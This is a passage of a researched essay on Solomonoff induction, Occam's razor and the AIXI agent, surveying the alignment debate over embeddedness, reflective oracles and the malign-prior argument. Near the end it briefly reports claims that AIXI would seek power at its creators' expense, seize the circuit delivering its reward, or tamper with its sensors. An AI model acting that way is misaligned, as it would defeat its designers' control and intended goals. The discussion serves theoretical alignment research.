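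But "eventually" can be a long way off, so a prior could put nearly all its probability on a single program a billion bits long without breaking this rule. Ashley, the sceptic in the dialogue, objects that the argument works for any way of counting complications. Counting wheels and gears instead of bits would lead to the same conclusion, so the argument gives no special support to program length.

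Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, disputes a more ambitious argument that many writings on the subject suggest. The argument is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations of the data and a theorem proves them reliable. Sterkenburg replies that one can describe the same predictors without mentioning simplicity, as the weighted mixtures of all "effective" processes, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approach from below. Under this description, the apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption that the data come from an effective process. The theorem then says that the predictors are reliable if this assumption holds, which gives Occam's razor no independent support.

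In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the coin flips needn't be fair. If one feeds the universal machine flips of a biased coin, a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone, but the resulting predictors belong to the same family and have the same kind of guarantee. The proof given earlier supports this, because it relies only on dominance, the fact that each rival has some positive weight, and not on program length.

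Lang gives one argument for the usual weights, which are based on Kolmogorov complexity. If a program can approach another set of weights from below, the usual weights are never smaller than those by more than a constant factor. Switching to such an alternative therefore can't improve the guarantee against any rival by more than a fixed number of bits. This is a real advantage, but it is dominance again, applied to the weights instead of the predictions.

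Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They have given up on an absolute notion of simplicity and favour short programs because those are the ones an observer can obtain. They say they "cannot be sure" that the method will predict accurately, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way in the twentieth century, arguing that it would succeed if any method could. Their position is respectable but much more modest than a justification of induction, and they still recommend a method that nobody can carry out.

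### Is every predictor an approximation?

Altair's last major claim is that "all prediction methods are approximations of Solomonoff induction", because Solomonoff induction tries all possibilities. Sterkenburg agrees, but in a sense that makes the claim trivial. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine and limit the search so that the only program it runs is that method. Bad weather models therefore count as approximations just as good ones do, so being an approximation in this sense is no evidence of a method's quality.

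A defender could fix the machine first and then raise the limits on program length and running time, so that the estimates approach the ideal. But this runs into a dilemma that Neth raised in 2023 and Sterkenburg cites. Defenders answer complaints about the choice of machine by saying that the different versions converge, and complaints about incomputability by saying that one can use a computable approximation. These replies conflict because computable approximations need not converge with each other. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails to learn some computable pattern, which another approximation may learn easily. On the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, Laplace's rule hovers around 1/2 forever, while a predictor that includes the alternating rule soon becomes almost certain of each next digit, so more data will not bring their predictions together.

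As Lang points out, at any finite stage one can't always know how good an estimate of Solomonoff's probabilities is. This makes it harder to defend treating the incomputable prior as the real standard and the approximations as ways of calculating it. Engineers can treat a rounded value of π this way because they know how far it is from π.

Experiments can partly answer whether successful AI systems happen to resemble the ideal. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used a simple type of neural network to compute Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. They set the network's parameters at random many times and recorded which functions came up before any training. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is a measure of its complexity based on the Lempel-Ziv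 compression algorithm. At that rate, a function that is 10 bits simpler comes up about 1,000 times as often. The pattern hardly changed when they drew the parameters from a different distribution.

This closely resembles Altair's rule that each extra bit halves a program's probability, with random parameters in place of random programs. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little use in treating it as a substitute for Solomonoff's prior. Lempel-Ziv compresses repeated stretches, so it would save almost no space on the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them. Every predictor favours whatever some compression scheme makes short. We need to know which kinds of data suit this particular bias, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't help with that.

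Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict sequences they had generated by running random programs with a time limit. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, did better than all the others, but got worse on sequences of unfamiliar length. The paper attributes this to how Transformers keep track of position. Ebtekar and colleagues add that training data, even from random programs, are compatible with any behaviour on new inputs, so the networks' success on new sequences must come partly from a bias they had before training.

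*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also reports an experiment by Wan and Mei (2025), who found that language models improve more from further training on examples they had predicted badly than on those they had predicted well. They interpret this as a sign that surprising examples cause the largest Bayesian updates. The result is weak evidence for that interpretation, because almost any learner has more room to improve where it does badly.

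Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, an unusually large share of parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Random settings therefore favour functions with small networks, which are related to short programs but not identical to them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) connects the weights of Transformers with Turing machines and proves bounds on how well the networks can compress data, but the bounds are asymptotic, so they leave the same gap for small data sets as the choice of machine does. Ebtekar and colleagues believe modern AI has moved closer to universal induction, but they leave open whether the bias in wide networks extends to all short programs and what the bias means for training in practice.

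## From predictor to agent: AIXI in alignment debates

Altair and Muehlhauser say little about agents in *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*. Early on, they remark that an algorithm for truth would let people write a program that finds truth, which they call an artificial intelligence. Near the end, Altair adds that many mathematicians work on extensions in which the computer learns to act as well as predict. The only such system in the tutorial is AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's approximation of AIXI, an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and then picks one. Altair mistakenly presents AIXI-tl as an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

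Works on AI alignment have nevertheless linked to the tutorial. Rob Bensinger's critique of AIXI, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (March 2014), links to it, as do *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* (June 2021) and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (February 2023). The links show that these writers found it a convenient introduction, but not that it influenced their results.

### How AIXI chooses

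Hutter introduced the AIXI agent in 2000. At every step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's hypotheses are programs that read its actions and print percepts. As in Solomonoff induction, a program p that has matched every percept so far keeps a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the definition in two parts. Put together, they say that at step t, with m as the last step, AIXI takes the action

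aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Each operator ranges over the symbol in brackets after it. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program p that prints the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ, so it is the universal prior with actions as an extra input. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum picks the agent's best response.

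Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for B, and a 5-bit program gives 3 for B and 0 for A. Action A scores 2^(−3) × 1 = 0.125 and B scores 2^(−5) × 3 = 0.094, so AIXI chooses A. (Dividing these scores by the total weight of the two programs gives expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.6.) But if the second program is only 4 bits long on another universal machine, B scores 0.188 and AIXI chooses B.

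AIXI is incomputable for the same reasons as Solomonoff induction. AIXI-tl considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action, and needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose each action. Its computing time therefore doubles with every bit added to the length limit; Altair mistakenly writes that it doubles with every bit of data. At a limit of 1,000 bits, AIXI-tl needs more than 10^300 steps per action.

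The claim that AIXI-tl approximates AIXI needs some qualification. AIXI-tl relies on proofs about how well candidate programs perform. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that AIXI-tl is better only than bounded algorithms that can be formally proven to do well. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that whether AIXI-tl converges to AIXI as its limits rise depends partly on the strength of the proof system.

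### A bad machine can do permanent harm

Changing the universal machine increases a predictor's total loss by at most a fixed number of bits. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that no such theorem is known for AIXI and discuss choices of machine that make AIXI "misbehave drastically". The difference is that an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

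In one example, an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step in a room with a door it can open once. A 2-bit program predicts that opening the door ends all reward forever, while a 5-bit program predicts that it raises the reward to 1 per step forever. The first program has eight times the weight of the second, so the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 1/9. Opening the door is worthwhile only if that probability is above 1/2, so the agent leaves it closed. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for staying put, so the odds remain 8 to 1 however long the agent waits. If the 5-bit program is the true one, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever. On a machine that needed 6 bits for the pessimistic program and still 5 for the other, the agent would have opened the door immediately.

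A designer could attach the same threat to every departure from a chosen routine, and AIXI would then follow the routine without ever testing the threat. Rigged machines do much less harm in prediction, where a bad hypothesis loses weight each time it predicts badly.

Leike and Hutter also undermine the claim that AIXI is optimal. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any behaviour, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes all others. The other standard measure, Legg-Hutter intelligence, averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only because the measure uses the same weights as AIXI's prior. Those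 weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, and a different choice can change the ranking of agents, so Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Their group at Google DeepMind includes Hutter and Shane Legg. But they define AIXI's optimality as the highest expected reward under the universal prior, and say that it doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. They also accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest addressing this by training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

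### An agent outside its world

Nobody can build AIXI, but studying it can help alignment researchers find flaws that more computing power wouldn't fix. A real system might fail because it lacks computing power, but if an agent with unlimited computing power fails, the problem must be in its design. Soares adds that there was no clear path to general AI when he wrote, so precisely specified toy models were a way to make progress on its safety. He considers AIXI a powerful one because a single equation covers tasks as different as computer vision and understanding language.

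Bensinger makes a similar distinction in *The Problem with AIXI*, a follow-up to his first post. He objects that Solomonoff induction is "Cartesian", but doesn't count its incomputability against it. The word refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. AIXI's hypotheses describe an environment that takes in actions and returns percepts, and the agent's own calculations happen outside it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a player, called Alexei, with Emmy, who, like any robot, is made of the same pieces as the world around her.

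Bensinger illustrates the danger with an example from Yudkowsky, in which AIXI drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. All of AIXI's past experience fits programs that keep producing percepts in the usual way. A program in which the percepts stop after the anvil falls needs extra bits, and no past observation supports them. AIXI therefore assigns a low probability to its own destruction, even when it is deciding whether to drop the anvil.

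A defender can answer that death needs no special treatment, because a program that prints a blank screen and zero reward forever after the impact is an ordinary computable hypothesis. The designers could also punish small injuries early on, and AIXI could generalize from these to anvils, much as children learn to avoid deadly dangers from smaller ones. This is a fair reply to the anvil example if the training comes before the experiment, but it doesn't put AIXI inside its own model. AIXI is incomputable and all its hypotheses are programs, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it.

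Soares looked for a case in which this gap leaves the agent worse off, however long it trains. In the Precommitment game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory and finds a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo and do nothing else that turn. A short hard-coded program wins easily. If Rob runs AIXI-tl, he can never win, however many times the game is repeated, because AIXI-tl controls only the register that holds its output, and Omega also checks the registers that hold its code.

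Soares offers a second game, in which Omega measures only Rob's temperature, to address the possible objection that Omega is reading Rob's mind. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can do a long calculation that reveals a way to exploit Omega, which would give Rob 3 and Omega nothing. If Omega defects, both get 1. Long calculations heat Rob up, so a cautious Omega defects whenever his temperature rises. Rob would do best to stay cool and get 2, but AIXI-tl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it always heats up and gets 1.

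A commenter proposed a way for Rob to win the first game by rearranging the registers. Rob could run AIXI-tl inside a larger program that treats each output as a complete new program for the robot, runs it and then restores AIXI-tl from a backup. Soares had already written that an agent whose output rewrites its own code is no longer AIXI-tl, but the commenter's version leaves AIXI-tl itself intact, which weakens the claim that a machine running AIXI-tl can't change its code. It doesn't solve the deeper problem, as the commenter partly conceded, because AIXI-tl still wouldn't understand that it might die, and someone else has to foresee which parts of the robot will matter and connect them to its output.

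Another long exchange under the post was about what AIXI could learn. One reader argued that some of its hypotheses simulate a robot running something very close to AIXI, and that evidence would eventually favour these. The reader then worked through an example with simulated physics and found that the simulation can predict what happens to the robot's circuits, but AIXI's formula still treats its next action as a free choice, whatever has happened to the circuits that are supposed to make it. The reader later became unsure again after closely reading another exposition of AIXI. On the usual reading of the formula, though, AIXI could have a complete model of a computer labelled "AIXI" and still have no reason to protect it as the source of its own future decisions.

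### Simulators inside the prior

Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection in 2016, and Mark Xu developed it in 2020 in a post called *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It applies to the predictor as well as the agent. The universal prior includes programs that simulate whole universes, and a program can be short even if it takes a very long time to run. Some of these universes might contain intelligent beings who realize that someone is making decisions with the universal prior. They could make an easily located part of their universe display a copy of that person's data, correct up to an important decision and then altered to suit their aims.

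Such a program might be shorter than the true one, which must describe our physics and then pick out one stream of observations from everything in the universe. The simulators might save bits by ignoring most streams and copying only those on which important decisions depend. If, for illustration, the true program took 800 bits and the simulators' program took 760, theirs would have 2^40 times the weight, or about a trillion times. When it gave a false prediction, the predictor would suffer a loss of about 40 bits, and the false program would be ruled out. That loss is well within the 800 bits that the guarantee for prediction allows, but the simulators would time the false prediction for the worst possible moment.

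Nobody has calculated the real lengths, and small changes can reverse the result. The simulators have to choose whose data to copy. If they divide their effort evenly among 2^50 possible targets, each target takes another 50 bits, which turns their 40-bit advantage into a 10-bit disadvantage. They also have to work out what a distant user of the prior will observe and which decisions will matter, even though nobody can use the exact prior.

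Penalizing slow programs is another possible defence. Altair mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to favour hypotheses that computers can run quickly, but warns that it may assume without justification that faster algorithms are more likely. With a penalty of one bit for every doubling of running time, a simulation that needed 2^200 steps would be penalized by 200 bits. But an exact simulation of our own universe might be just as slow, so the true program could receive the same penalty.

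The argument therefore raises serious doubt about the universal prior as an ideal, but it is weak evidence about any system that people could build. A predictor with ordinary computing power can't simulate civilizations to find out what they would say. Designers who try to approximate the universal prior still need to answer the argument, because better approximations would come closer to sharing whatever is wrong with it.

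### Attempts at repair

Solomonoff induction assumes that one can know what every program outputs, but a real reasoner is often unsure of the result of a calculation it hasn't finished, such as a distant digit of π. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, addresses this uncertainty. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. It treats these probabilities as market prices, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Unlike Solomonoff induction, it is computable, though far too slow for practical use. It can also assign probabilities to statements about its own future beliefs, but it isn't an agent and has no rule for choosing actions.

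The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so that it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. People usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* provides one, using a very simple environment in which each percept copies the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, this "joint AIXI" never becomes reliably certain of the copying rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero. AIXI's own prior always gives that sequence at least a fixed positive probability.

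An adversary chooses the troublesome action sequences, which are incomputable. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the result is less damning than it looks. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the predictions to add up to 1, as Solomonoff wanted, lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

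The same difficulty arises in a world with several agents. If two AIXIs meet, each is part of the other's environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that neither can represent the other correctly, because AIXI is more powerful than any of its hypotheses. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it means finding a set of strategies that is wide enough to be interesting and lets players give some probability to each other's best strategies.

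Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve this problem with *reflective oracles*, which were introduced in 2015. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. A machine could ask an oracle whether the machine is more likely to print 1 than 0, then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes, the machine prints 0, and if it answers no, the machine prints 1, so any fixed answer is wrong. Putnam used the same trick against computable predictors. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the probabilities are exactly balanced. If it answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time, so the probabilities are balanced and the random answer is allowed.

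With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Players who use this set in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. A similar result holds when players don't know the game and choose actions by a randomized method called Thompson sampling. The strategies are *limit-computable*, which means a program's successive estimates eventually settle on the right answer, though one can't tell when they have.

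This largely answers the objection that AIXI can't represent agents like itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter add that a reflective version of AIXI may be easier to approximate than the original. They say the reflective version's main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would approach improving itself, the problem Soares cared about most.

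*Value Under Ignorance* discusses the probability missing from the universal prior because some programs stop printing. This is a technical nuisance for a predictor, but an agent has to decide what the missing probability means. It can be read as a chance of death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts at half its value, and each later step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

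The other reading is that the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. If rewards can be 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and both readings give the same values. In the example, however, the lowest reward is 1. This agent therefore counts at least 1 for every step after the programs stop producing output. Always taking action 2 is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent would choose action 2, which the first reading treats as deadly. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism.

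The same work replaces AIXI's reward with a much wider range of goals. Wyeth and Hutter cite an alignment concern, that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. Bensinger had similarly objected that AIXI pursues only its reward signal and would take control of the circuit that delivers it. The new goals can depend on anything in the agent's history of actions and percepts, so a designer no longer has to express them as a stream of rewards. But they still depend on what the agent perceives, so an agent that can tamper with its sensors could satisfy many of them without changing the world as its designer intended.

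Genewein and colleagues write that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. They also see a possible link to current AI systems. Training a large model to predict internet text resembles the predictive half of AIXI, and the planning software that developers add around such models resembles the half that chooses actions. They call the arguments for this link "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.
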